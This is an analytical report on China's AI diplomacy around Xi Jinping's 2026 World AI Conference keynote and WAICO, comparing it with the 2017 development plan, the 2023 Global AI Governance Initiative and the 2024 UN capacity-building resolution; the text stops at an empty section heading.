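# Xi Jinping's 2026 World AI Conference keynote and China's earlier AI governance initiatives

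## The 2026 World AI Conference and the terms of Chinese AI diplomacy

The World AI Conference (WAIC) is a trade fair and policy meeting that China has held in Shanghai every year since 2018. The 2026 edition ran from 17 to 20 July. Xi Jinping, China's president and Communist Party leader, attended in person for the first time and gave the opening keynote. Other attendees included President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, Prime Ministers Hun Manet of Cambodia and Anutin Charnvirakul of Thailand, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres, according to Xinhua's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference and High-Level Meeting* (2026). On 16 July, the day before the conference opened, representatives of 29 countries signed a treaty founding the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based intergovernmental body. Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China, according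 to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026).

How much of this was new? Xi presented it as the latest step in a series. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, listed what China had already done:

- the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles he announced in October 2023 (the 2023 Initiative)
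- a UN General Assembly resolution of 2024 on capacity building, meaning training, equipment and advice that help a country develop, use and regulate AI itself
- the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All, also of 2024 (the 2024 Capacity Plan)
- an offer to extend abroad AI Plus, China's policy of spreading AI through every industry and public service
- the proposal for WAICO

He left out two texts that matter for the comparison. The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of 2017 (the 2017 Plan) aimed to make China the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. China published the second, the 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan (the 2025 Action Plan), at WAIC 2025.

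Press coverage of a summit tends to conflate new wording, new promises and new institutions. Xi's presence complicates matters further, because a leader can give a message more authority without changing its content.

### From a letter to a keynote

WAIC grew out of industrial policy. Thome (2026) traces this history in *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference*, a study for the Jamestown Foundation. The State Council released the 2017 Plan in July of that year. By late October, the Shanghai government had issued its own opinions on carrying out the plan, aiming to turn the city into an AI hub. The first conference followed in September 2018. Shanghai's action plan for 2019–2021 listed WAIC among its "hub-type innovation platforms", meant to draw innovation resources from around the world to the city.

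The hosts of the 2018 conference included the Chinese Academy of Engineering and the Shanghai government, according to USITO's *China's top leadership endorses artificial intelligence*. Experts and business people from nearly 40 countries and regions attended, along with more than 200 companies. Li Qiang, then the Party secretary of Shanghai, read out a letter from Xi, and Vice Premier Liu He gave a speech, according to Xinhua's *China willing to share opportunities in digital economy* (2018).

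That letter already contains much of what came later. Xi wrote that AI raised new issues in law, security, employment, ethics and governance, and that countries needed to deepen their cooperation to handle them. He added that China was ready to join others in promoting development, safeguarding security and sharing the results, and he named technology exchange, data sharing and application markets as areas to work on.

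"Security" translates *anquan*, which also means safety, an ambiguity common to Chinese texts on AI. In Xinhua's bilingual version, *习近平致信祝贺2018世界人工智能大会开幕* (2018), "governance" translates *zhengfu zhili*, literally governance by government. That suggests Xi was thinking more about the problems AI creates for running a state than about international rules for the technology. Xinhua's account of the letter contains nothing about the UN, developing countries as a group, or a new organisation.

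For some years the conference drew attention mainly for its guests. Alibaba founder Jack Ma debated Elon Musk there in 2019, and Thome lists Henry Kissinger, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt among later speakers.

By July 2024 the event had a second title, High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance, and Li Qiang had returned, now as premier. *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony* (2024), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that he recalled Xi's letter and repeated most of the problems it listed. Li also asked countries to coordinate their "development strategies, governance rules, and technical standards", a phrase Xi repeated almost unchanged in 2026. He called for an international mechanism in which every country could take part. In hindsight, this looks like an early version of WAICO, which Li proposed at the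 same conference on 26 July 2025, as Cao reported in *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025).

The premier delivered the government's message at the conference in each of the two years before Xi gave the 2026 keynote. Xi attended in person, whereas he had usually sent letters to such events, including the World Intelligence Expo in June 2024 and the World Smart Industry Expo in September 2025.

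The guest list also changed. In 2024 the foreign guests whom the ministry named were the president of Brazil's supreme court, the head of the New Development Bank and the head of a UN agency. In 2026 a president and two prime ministers came. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that 102 countries and international organisations sent official representatives, about 80 of which took part in the High-Level Meeting, and that more than 1,100 companies attended. Cao's figure for 2025 was "upwards of 40" countries and international organisations. These counts come from the organisers or state media and do not measure quite the same thing each year, but the increase from 2025 to 2026 is large even allowing for those differences.

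Thome argues that the conference gradually changed from a forum for domestic policy into a tool for Beijing's bid for leadership abroad, while American participation fell away. The change in purpose is well supported, though "domestic" slightly understates the scope of the early years, since the city's officials announced international ambitions before the first conference opened. The evidence for the American decline is thinner. Thome observes that none of the well-known Western technologists and former officials from earlier years appeared in 2026, but Kissinger had died in 2023, and the absence of a few famous people is weak evidence about participation in a conference with 432 foreign guest speakers.

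Shanghai's vice-mayor, Chen Jie, went further than Thome, calling the 2026 meeting "China's first high-level diplomatic event in the AI sector" in Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). That description fits only if "high-level" means heads of state, since the premier opened a conference with "High-Level Meeting" in its name in both 2024 and 2025.

### Who speaks for China

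Several offices make Chinese AI policy, and their statements do not carry equal authority. Xi sets the political line as head of the Party. The premier runs the State Council, China's cabinet, which issued the 2017 Plan. The foreign ministry negotiates treaties and handles the UN, so Wang Yi promoted WAICO at a press conference in June 2026 and later signed the WAICO agreement. Zhao covered the press conference in *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026).

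At WAIC 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission (the planning commission), which steers economic policy, released a collection of AI success stories from more than 20 countries and an eight-point Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development (the 2026 Cooperation Plan). The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and much of AI, issued a separate initiative on governing AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

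Several government bodies conduct China's AI diplomacy, and the division of labour between them is untidy. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists five central bodies that organised WAIC 2026 with the host city: the foreign ministry, the planning commission, and the ministries of industry, education and science. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation meetings the following week, the industry ministry was scheduled to host the ministers, and the cyberspace regulator was scheduled to host a forum on AI. A foreign government that wants to know China's position may therefore have to read three or four texts from different bodies.

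In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, a forum of expert comments, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that Xi made his richest earlier remarks on AI in study sessions of the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body, and outsiders saw only summaries. He gave the July 2026 keynote in public, and the government released the full text, which makes close comparison possible. Xi was also addressing a domestic audience. Samm Sacks of New America, who attended, describes the language on stage as careful signals that Chinese companies will interpret and may benefit from following.

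### What each kind of text commits anyone to

The documents have similar titles and very different force.

| Kind of text | Example | Who has to agree | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic plan | 2017 Plan | The State Council | Chinese ministries and local governments are expected to act; foreign states owe nothing |
| Initiative | 2023 Initiative | China alone | Principles that other states may endorse or ignore |
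| Action plan | 2024 Capacity Plan, 2025 Action Plan, 2026 Cooperation Plan | China alone | Offers and proposals, as firm as the figures and dates in them |
| Chair's statement | WAIC 2026 | The host | A record of what the host takes the meeting to have supported |
| UN General Assembly resolution | The 2024 resolution on capacity building | A majority of voting states, or all by consensus | A recommendation to states, but an instruction to the UN's own machinery |
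| Treaty | WAICO agreement | Each state that joins | Legal obligations for members once it is in force |

Domestic plans are often the most effective of these, although they look the least diplomatic. Shanghai turned the 2017 Plan into a local programme in about three months. Initiatives that China announces abroad get no comparable follow-through, because no official in another country is accountable for them.

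The label "initiative" can mislead, because Chinese offices use it for Xi's statement of principles, a regulator's proposal about agents and the AI Plus offer, which is closer to an aid and trade programme. The Shanghai Declaration of 2024 is also hard to classify. Thome writes of "signatories" who agreed to it, but the foreign ministry reported only that the conference issued it. If the ministry's wording is exact, the declaration belongs with the chair's statements.

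The 2026 chair's statement is typical of such documents. It opens with what "the Conference" noted, recognised and stressed, then moves to numbered points phrased as "we should" and "we advocate". It calls for urgent action on the uneven distribution of AI resources but does not say who should act. Such a statement helps show what China wanted more than 100 delegations to be associated with, but it is poor evidence of what they accepted.

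Each government has to sign a treaty to accept it, so it is clear which ones have. Signing is usually a first step, though, and states normally become bound only when they ratify.

### American chip controls and the two UN bodies

Xi told the conference that countries should oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a remark probably aimed at American control of advanced chips. Since 2022 the US Commerce Department has restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI processors and the machines that make them, to slow China's progress in computing and AI. Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes a tightening in 2023, after the chipmaker Nvidia had designed products that fell just under the limits, another in 2024 that covered high-bandwidth memory, and then both tightening and loosening under President Trump. His administration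 rescinded a Biden rule that would have rationed chips worldwide, and in August 2025 it approved sales to China of Nvidia's H20, a chip modified to meet the controls, in return for 15% of the proceeds. In January 2026 Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the more powerful H200 from presumed refusal to case-by-case review and capped shipments to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States. Three days before Xi's speech the responsible official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In November the department addressed indirect access with new rules on remote use of chips in overseas data centres and licensing checks on shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia,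 Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the five countries named in EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). Two of the five, Indonesia and Brazil, had signed the WAICO treaty four months earlier.

The UN had meanwhile set up two bodies, whose work is limited to non-military AI under the General Assembly's resolution of 26 August 2025, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years and write one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of up to two days where governments, companies and researchers discuss that report and compare their approaches. The Assembly appointed the panel in February 2026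 by 117 votes to 2. The United States, which had demanded a recorded vote and objected to a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, voted against, as did Paraguay. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* also records China's request that the panel treat capacity building as a core issue. The first Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, ten days before Xi spoke. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations beforehand, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The governments' ranking favours China's approach, since governments vote at the UN and sign treaties. The second Dialogue is due in New York in May 2027, alongside a review at which the Assembly may decide whether either body continues.

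## The 2017 plan and its 2030 goal

Xi does not include the 2017 Plan in his list of Chinese contributions, and it reads very differently from the texts he does include. The full translation in DigiChina's *China’s ‘New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan’* (2017) shows that the plan deals mostly with research, industry, talent and infrastructure inside China.

The State Council began the plan by assessing China's position. It ranked China second in the world for AI papers and patents and claimed a lead in voice and visual recognition. It also admitted that China lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far fewer top researchers than it needed. It set three deadlines for closing the gap.

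| Deadline | Technology | Core AI industry | Related industries | Laws, ethics and safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan | First ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some areas |
| 2025 | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications lead the world | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | First laws, regulations and ethical norms; ability to assess and control AI security |
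| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications reach world-leading levels; China is the "primary AI innovation center" | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan | More comprehensive laws, regulations and ethical norms |

The 2020 output target required the fastest growth. Caixin's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) cites an estimate of 15.2 billion yuan for the industry in 2017, so the State Council was asking for a tenfold increase in three years. The later targets required growth of only about 20% a year.

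China has partly met the plan's legal goal for 2025. Its regulators require companies to register algorithms and undergo security assessments, and lawmakers added AI safety language to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025. But in March 2026 the legislature's Standing Committee promised only to strengthen "legislative research" on AI. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a review of that month's policy documents, found no sign that a comprehensive AI law was close.

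### What "primary AI innovation centre" meant

In explaining the 2030 goal, the State Council wrote that China would have an important influence on international AI research and occupy the "commanding heights" of the technology. Its industry would be as competitive as any in the world, and it would have a number of world-leading centres for innovation and training. Apart from the output figures, the State Council set no measures for these aims, such as how many leading models, papers or researchers China should have.

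Translations of the phrase also differ. The DigiChina translators wrote "the world's primary AI innovation center". One of them, Elsa Kania, used "premier" in a commentary published alongside the translation, while Caixin reported the goal as becoming "a major center". The Chinese adjective, *zhuyao*, can mean main or major, and Chinese has no articles to show whether the drafters meant one such centre or several. Whether China has met the goal depends a good deal on which reading is right.

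In Creemers, Triolo and colleagues' *China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (2017), translators Paul Triolo and Graham Webster doubted that any one nation could lead in AI generally, because many applications depend on data tied to a language or a place. They wrote that a Chinese company with unmatched language technology for Chinese users could not necessarily sell it in other languages. That example is now dated, since Chinese language models have users all over the world, but they were right that a country can lead in some parts of AI and trail in others.

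Rogier Creemers called the plan "not a moonshot" and thought it closer to a wish list. In his view, it said little about how to achieve its goals beyond spending money, and it included some phrases only to keep rival ministries happy. He also warned against reading it as a bid for world domination, since its drafters were mainly worried about domestic problems such as healthcare costs in an ageing country. His description fits most of the text, though the opening pages are more combative than he suggests.

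### Foreign competition and international rules

One aim in the plan's opening paragraph is to build China's "first-mover advantage". The State Council then described AI as a new focus of international competition, said developed countries were trying to seize the initiative, and tied China's response to national security. A separate section covers the exchange of AI technology between the armed forces and civilian companies.

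The plan treats openness mainly as a way to gain a competitive advantage. "Open-Source and Open" is one of its four basic principles, and the paragraph under that heading is about sharing among universities, companies and the military, and drawing on innovation resources worldwide. In 2026, by contrast, Xi presented open source as a form of cooperation between countries.

The State Council also encouraged Chinese companies to help write international standards, or lead the work, so that Chinese AI products would find markets abroad. It offered to help companies buy foreign firms or open research centres overseas. It wanted AI to spread faster in the countries of the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme.

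In this part of the plan, the State Council wanted to "promote the establishment of international AI organizations" and to draw up international standards jointly. The sentence appears in a chapter on resources for industry, between Belt and Road research centres and service platforms for AI companies, and it doesn't mention governments as members. The State Council probably meant industry or standards bodies rather than an intergovernmental organization like WAICO.

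The 2017 plan covers international rules in little more than a sentence, in its section on law and ethics. China would "actively participate in global governance of AI", work with others on laws and international rules, and study shared problems such as safety supervision and "robot alienation". *Alienation* (*yihua*) is a Marxist term for when something people make comes to dominate them, so the phrase may refer to a version of the loss-of-control problem that Xi raised nine years later. The plan does not mention the UN or developing countries as a group.

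The plan has much more on domestic regulation. The State Council wanted rules on civil and criminal liability, privacy and accountability, supervision of AI from algorithm design to use, and penalties for data abuse. Triolo and Webster called this recognition of the need for rules "uncommonly foresighted", which seems right for 2017. The plan also contains the phrase "safe, reliable, and controllable", and Xi used the same Chinese phrase in 2026. Still, the section on regulation is about laws and norms "that promote the development of AI", and it is in a chapter on measures to support the plan's industrial goals.

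The bureaucracy also treated the plan as industrial policy. According to *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018), the science ministry led the office that carried out the plan, and 15 other agencies took part. Three military organisations had seats. Triolo and Goodrich did not include the foreign ministry, which later handled WAICO, among the bodies they expected to matter. The 2017 Plan was therefore a governance document only in the domestic sense, and it put growth ahead of governance.

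### Xi's trillion yuan

Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) presents Beijing's push to set global rules as a new dimension of the 2017 Plan, and Thome traces WAIC to the same plan. Xi made neither connection, and his own list of initiatives starts in 2023.

People in China connect the plan with the present, at least when discussing industry. An account on a Fudan University website runs from the 2017 Plan through two five-year plans to the announcement that the core industries of the "intelligent economy" have passed one trillion yuan. Xi used the same figure in his keynote. Its bilingual text, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), describes "core smart economy industries" as worth at least 1 trillion yuan. That looks very similar to the plan's target for 2030, which raises the question of whether China reached it four years early.

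Official statistics suggest that China's core AI industry reached three times the 400 billion yuan that the 2017 Plan had set as its target for 2025. Li Lecheng, the industry minister, put the industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan that year, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). In August 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under his ministry, published the same estimate and put growth at 40%, as Xinhua reported in *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026).

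"Core smart economy industries" and "core AI industry" are different labels, and officials do not use either consistently. The China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID), a second institute under the same ministry, treats the two as equivalent, but its figure for 2025 is far larger, at 4.77 trillion yuan (Ma, 2026, *China's AI core industry to hit 12.6t yuan by 2030*). Three months earlier, CCID's own think tank had quoted the ministry's figure of just over 900 billion yuan as of September 2025 (赛迪智库, 2026, *人工智能将迎来进一步升级跃迁*).

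The broader term, "smart economy", is even less precise. In Ma's *Smart economy gateway to immense potential* (2026), the economist Huang Qunhui includes both traditional industries that use AI and new businesses built on it. Xi's word "core" presumably excludes most of the traditional industries, but he did not say exactly what it covers.

The 2017 Plan does not define its "core industry" either, and statisticians are only now working on a definition. The academy that published the 1.2 trillion estimate has led the drafting of two standards on what counts as the AI sector and as an AI company. The conference paper *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Core Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2026) proposes counting computing services, data services, algorithmic models and smart devices, and describes trial calculations for provinces. Including smart devices could greatly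 change the total, depending on how many phones and cars qualify.

Xi's speechwriters most likely rounded down the ministry's figure of 1.2 trillion and applied the newer label to it. If they had been using the 4.77 trillion figure, they would hardly have written "at least" one trillion. If so, the comparison with 2017 is a reasonable rough guide, and China passed the 2030 output target in 2025. But the figures don't come from one fixed series, and Xi did not claim to have met the target.

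Output is also a weak measure of innovation, because a country can raise it a lot by building data centres. According to the academy's breakdown, applications made up 55% of the industry in 2025, infrastructure 38%, and models and frameworks only 7%. Infrastructure grew by 59% and accounted for about half of the year's total increase.

Officials have not raised the target for AI-related industries to match. Zheng Shanjie, head of the planning commission, said in March 2026 that these industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). The 2017 Plan set the same figure. CCID forecasts 12.6 trillion yuan for the core industry alone. The two forecasts can both be right only if the total ends up far above Zheng's minimum or the two bodies are counting different things.

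### How close China is to the 2030 goal

Chinese models have improved quickly in 2026. On 10 March, Chinese developers had seven of the top 28 models in the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent ranking, according to Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026). Chatham House reported that by August, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the Vals Index, behind two of Anthropic's Claude models.

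Anthropic therefore still held the top two places on that ranking. Its models are closed, while Kimi K3 is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and modify it. China's position looks strongest in open-weight models. Alibaba's Qwen family alone has nearly one billion downloads, according to Chatham House, which cites the South China Morning Post.

One ranking is weak evidence, but in DigiChina's forum on the keynote, Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group also described Chinese models as approaching the frontier and closing the gap with their American competitors.

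As of August, China had reached the 2030 goal if it meant becoming a major centre of AI innovation, but not if it meant becoming the primary one, though that gap looked small enough to close in four more years. Chips are the obvious obstacle. The State Council listed high-end chips among China's weaknesses in 2017, and the national plan adopted in 2026 still lists them as a priority for catching up.

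The 2017 Plan affects China's diplomacy most directly through the country's technical standing. Chatham House argues that Beijing's bid to lead on governance would gain little support without models that people abroad want to use. That seems right, whether or not the plan's drafters were planning for WAICO.

### AI Plus and the 15th Five-Year Plan

Domestic policy now puts more weight on using AI than on inventing it. The main policy document is the State Council's (2025) opinions on AI Plus, issued in August 2025. Its goals are for the core industries of the smart economy to grow rapidly by 2027 and for the smart economy to become an important source of growth by 2030, with a further stage to 2035, according to China Daily (2026). The 2017 Plan already contained long passages on AI in factories, farms, hospitals and courts, but they came after the sections on basic research.

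On 12 March 2026, China's legislature adopted the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers the whole economy from 2026 to 2030. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* counts 30 mentions of AI in it and notes that the previous five-year plan treated AI mainly as a field of frontier research. The new plan, translated in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, covers computing power, training data, chips and AI agents, and then AI Plus sector by sector. It also briefly mentions exploring paths towards "general AI". The Chinese term can also mean artificial general intelligence, a system that matches people across most tasks, but the wording is cautious and gives no date.

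Observers disagree about how much enthusiasm for AI the five-year plan shows. Caixin's commentator found its tone on AI "remarkably subdued". Rebecca Arcesati, writing before the plan's adoption in *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, expected planners to bet heavily on AI and warned of hype. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) highlights a pledge of "extraordinary measures" and reports that many researchers noticed an air of confidence.

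The plan's table of targets helps explain the disagreement. AI takes up a good deal of the text, but none of the 20 main indicators is specific to it. The closest is the share of GDP from core digital industries, which is forecast to rise from 10.5% to 12.5% by 2030 but is not a binding target. The chapter on objectives calls for a "leading or co-leading position globally in more fields", which is more modest than the 2017 language and easier to achieve.

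The five-year plan went further on safety than any earlier one. It called for managing risk throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response, close to what Xi had told the Politburo in April 2025 and would repeat at WAIC. The only risks it named were data abuse, deepfakes and breaches of privacy. It gave more attention to employment, with provisions for tracking AI's effect on jobs and retraining workers. That same month, Li Qiang's annual work report called for "improving AI governance", the first time such a report had mentioned the subject.

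The five-year plan changes little on international governance, repeating China's preference for broad multilateral arrangements and its support for capacity building in the Global South. But its science chapter also promises support for setting up international science and technology organisations "on Chinese territory". Li had proposed WAICO the previous July, with Shanghai as its likely home. The 2017 plan's sentence about international AI organisations did not specify a location.

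## The 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and the UN resolution of 2024

The 2017 Plan mentioned international rules only briefly, but six years later Xi put forward a whole document about them. On 18 October 2023 he told the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing that China would launch a Global AI Governance Initiative, and the foreign ministry posted the full text on its website two days later. Over the next fourteen months Chinese diplomats followed it with a UN resolution, a training plan and a group of interested countries. These texts share many phrases but differ considerably in what they call for, and the one that most governments supported departs furthest from Xi's wording.

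### Why Xi chose the Belt and Road Forum

The forum brings together the Belt and Road countries, most of them developing, so its audience was receptive to a text that ends by asking for developing countries to have more say. In its *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs also tied the announcement to three earlier "global initiatives" by Xi, on development, security and civilization. None of those is mainly about technology; the ministry was fitting AI into an existing diplomatic programme.

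China probably had a commercial reason too, though neither Xi nor the ministry gave one. In *South-South cooperation*, a note for the consultancy Sinolytics, Tao (2025) links China's AI diplomacy to the Digital Silk Road, the part of the Belt and Road that covers telecoms and data networks. Tao argues that developing countries are generally more open to Chinese technology than Europe or the United States are, and that governance projects help sell it.

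The US Commerce Department announced its 2023 tightening of the chip controls on 17 October, the day before Xi spoke. Chinese officials can't have written the Initiative overnight in response, but they wrote it when the controls had been in place for a year, and it condemns "unilateral coercive measures", Beijing's usual term for American sanctions and export restrictions.

Two weeks after the speech, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and invited China. A legal note, *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), lists the G7's guiding principles for AI developers, President Biden's executive order on AI and the Bletchley Declaration, all of which came within about a fortnight of the Initiative. Twenty-eight states, including China, and the European Union endorsed the Declaration. Because China had published the Initiative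 beforehand, it arrived at the summit with its own position, which may well have been the aim, although no official said so.

### The Initiative paragraph by paragraph

The official English text of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has three introductory paragraphs followed by eleven suggestions. Ten begin "We should" and one begins "We must". "We" seems to mean every country.

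In its introduction, the Global AI Governance Initiative calls on countries to give equal weight to development and security, and to make AI "more secure, reliable, controllable, and equitable". The first three adjectives were already in the 2017 Plan, and the Initiative added "equitable", the only one of the four meant for foreign readers. Chinese officials use "controllable" (*kekong*) to mean human control of a machine, but also political control, cybersecurity or reliance on domestic technology.

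**People-centred AI.** The Initiative says AI should increase human wellbeing and help with problems such as climate change, "on the premise of ensuring social security". "Social security" here almost certainly means keeping society secure, not welfare benefits such as pensions. In the same sentence, the Initiative calls for respect for "the rights and interests of humanity", but the phrase "human rights" does not appear in the document.

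China said that anyone who supplies AI to another country should respect that country's sovereignty and strictly obey its laws. China also opposed using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in another country's internal affairs, "social systems and social order".

**AI for good.** The Initiative says countries should follow international law, align AI with "common values" that include democracy and freedom, and work together to keep AI away from terrorists and organised criminals. It also calls on all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent with military AI. This is the only place where it asks more of powerful states, including China.

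**Equal rights and exclusive groups.** In the initiative's most pointed paragraph, China said all countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or "social system". By that principle, Communist rule would be no reason to restrict a country's access. China called for sharing knowledge and releasing technology on open-source terms. It opposed ideological lines, exclusive groups that hold other countries back, technological monopolies and coercive measures that disrupt supply chains. China did not name the United States, but the criticism was clearly aimed at it.

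**Testing and human control.** The Initiative calls on countries to test AI systems according to their level of risk, with different rules for different tiers and categories. It also calls on developers to make systems easier to explain and predict, and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", a phrase that Chinese officials expanded in later texts. Tiers are a sensible and quite conventional idea, but the Initiative does not define them, or say who would run the tests or what should happen to a system that failed.

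The Initiative says governments should "gradually" improve their laws to protect privacy and data. It opposes theft, tampering, leaks and other illegal collection of personal information. This wording does not cover data collection that a state authorises for itself by law, and the Initiative does not mention surveillance.

In three short paragraphs, the Global AI Governance Initiative asks developers to avoid bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender, and calls for ethical guidelines, reviews and clear lines of responsibility. It also encourages the use of AI to prevent AI risks. Most governments' AI principles include similar provisions.

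The 2023 initiative calls for international rules to be developed gradually, with wide participation and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". Companies and civil society may take part. Decisions should be made by consensus, which in practice would let any one government block a rule it disliked.

The last paragraph of the 2023 initiative calls for aid to developing countries, a greater voice for them, and "equal rights, equal opportunities, and equal rules" in developing and governing AI. It also supports discussions at the UN on setting up an international institution to govern AI.

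The Initiative consists almost entirely of principles. It contains no figures, dates or budgets and assigns no tasks to Chinese ministries. On aid, the English text reads "Efforts should be made", without specifying by whom. The closest it comes to a commitment is its support for discussions on a UN institution, which showed other governments what China would back. But a government can support discussions without joining, funding or obeying any institution that results, and when China founded an AI organisation in 2026, it used a separate treaty.

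### From a letter to a resolution

China took the Initiative to the UN within a week. Zhang (2023), in *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, asked the Secretary-General to circulate it, and the UN issued it on 30 October as General Assembly document A/78/565. Member states routinely have letters circulated this way without a vote, so the document number can make the text look more official than it is. Zhang also had to place the text under the Assembly's agenda, and he listed it under five items, including information technology for development, cybercrime and, more surprisingly, the convention on biological weapons.

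The United States got the first resolution on AI through the General Assembly. It passed on 21 March 2024 with 123 co-sponsors, including China, according to *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution* (Lederer, 2024). Axios' *Scoop* (2024) treated China's signature as a rare diplomatic victory for Washington.

China then negotiated a resolution of its own, on AI capacity building. It held four rounds of consultations with member states, according to Xinhua's *China leads global AI cooperation as 140 nations co-sponsor UN resolution* (2024). The draft of 25 June in the UN General Assembly's records has 28 sponsors, none of them Western. They include Egypt, Indonesia, Nigeria, Pakistan, Zambia, Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela. Six days later, the number had passed 140. The United States joined the sponsors at the last minute, according to Zhang's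 China Daily report *UN adopts resolution on AI that China proposed* (2024). Foreign Minister Wang Yi later gave the final number as 143.

The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 1 July 2024, but consensus alone is weak evidence of enthusiasm. *Worried about Increasing Extreme Violence Worldwide*, the UN's summary of the day, records that the Assembly adopted three other resolutions the same way, creating international days for fair play in sport, the Kiswahili language and conjoined twins. The resolution's 143 sponsors are better evidence, because a government has to choose to add its name.

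### What the Assembly agreed to

The adopted text, UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024), has 15 operative paragraphs, the part of a resolution that sets out what the Assembly wants done. Six of them begin "Calls upon" and five begin "Encourages". The main requests are these:

- Countries that can afford it should offer more training, technical help, joint laboratories and research cooperation to developing countries.
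- They should also transfer technology, but "on mutually agreed terms", so the owner can refuse.
- Governments should expand access to digital infrastructure and skills, and protect linguistic diversity in the data used to train language models.
- Everyone should promote a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI.
- UN agencies should help within their existing mandates and resources.
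- The Secretary-General should report to the Assembly's eightieth session, which opened in September 2025, on the problems developing countries face in building AI capacity.

Only the last of these is a specific task with a deadline, and the Assembly gave the Secretary-General no extra money for it. Bloomberg's *UN General Assembly Adopts China-Backed Resolution on AI* (2024) called the resolution "largely symbolic", which is fair if it is judged by what it obliges governments to do.

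The Chinese resolution was also less distinctively Chinese than its sponsorship suggests. The American resolution of March had already covered digital divides, funding, technology transfer and capacity building. The Chinese one omits "controllable" and borrows the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", which came from Biden's executive order, according to the legal note on the March resolution. Fu Cong, who had succeeded Zhang Jun as China's UN ambassador, told reporters that the two resolutions complemented each other and that the American one was more general.

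The resolution does not mention sovereignty, exclusive groups, monopolies or coercive measures, all of which appear in the 2023 Initiative. It also excludes military AI, which the Initiative covered in one sentence. "Equal rights" became "equal opportunities", and the call to release technology on open-source terms became a note that open-source software has both benefits and risks. The resolution does not propose an institution to govern AI. It supports a "central and coordinating role" for the UN in development cooperation, whereas Fu said China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in AI governance.

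The 25 June draft matches the adopted text, so any bargaining over these points happened in the earlier consultations. China may have given up some phrases to win sponsors, or may never have proposed them. Either way, the United States could sponsor the resulting text.

China did get one useful phrase out of the resolution. On 21 June the US Treasury had proposed limits on American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing. Fu criticised the proposal on the day the resolution was adopted, and said that such measures did not foster an inclusive business environment. The United States had just sponsored a resolution calling for such an environment, though it could answer that a recommendation does not override its security laws.

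### The Shanghai Declaration

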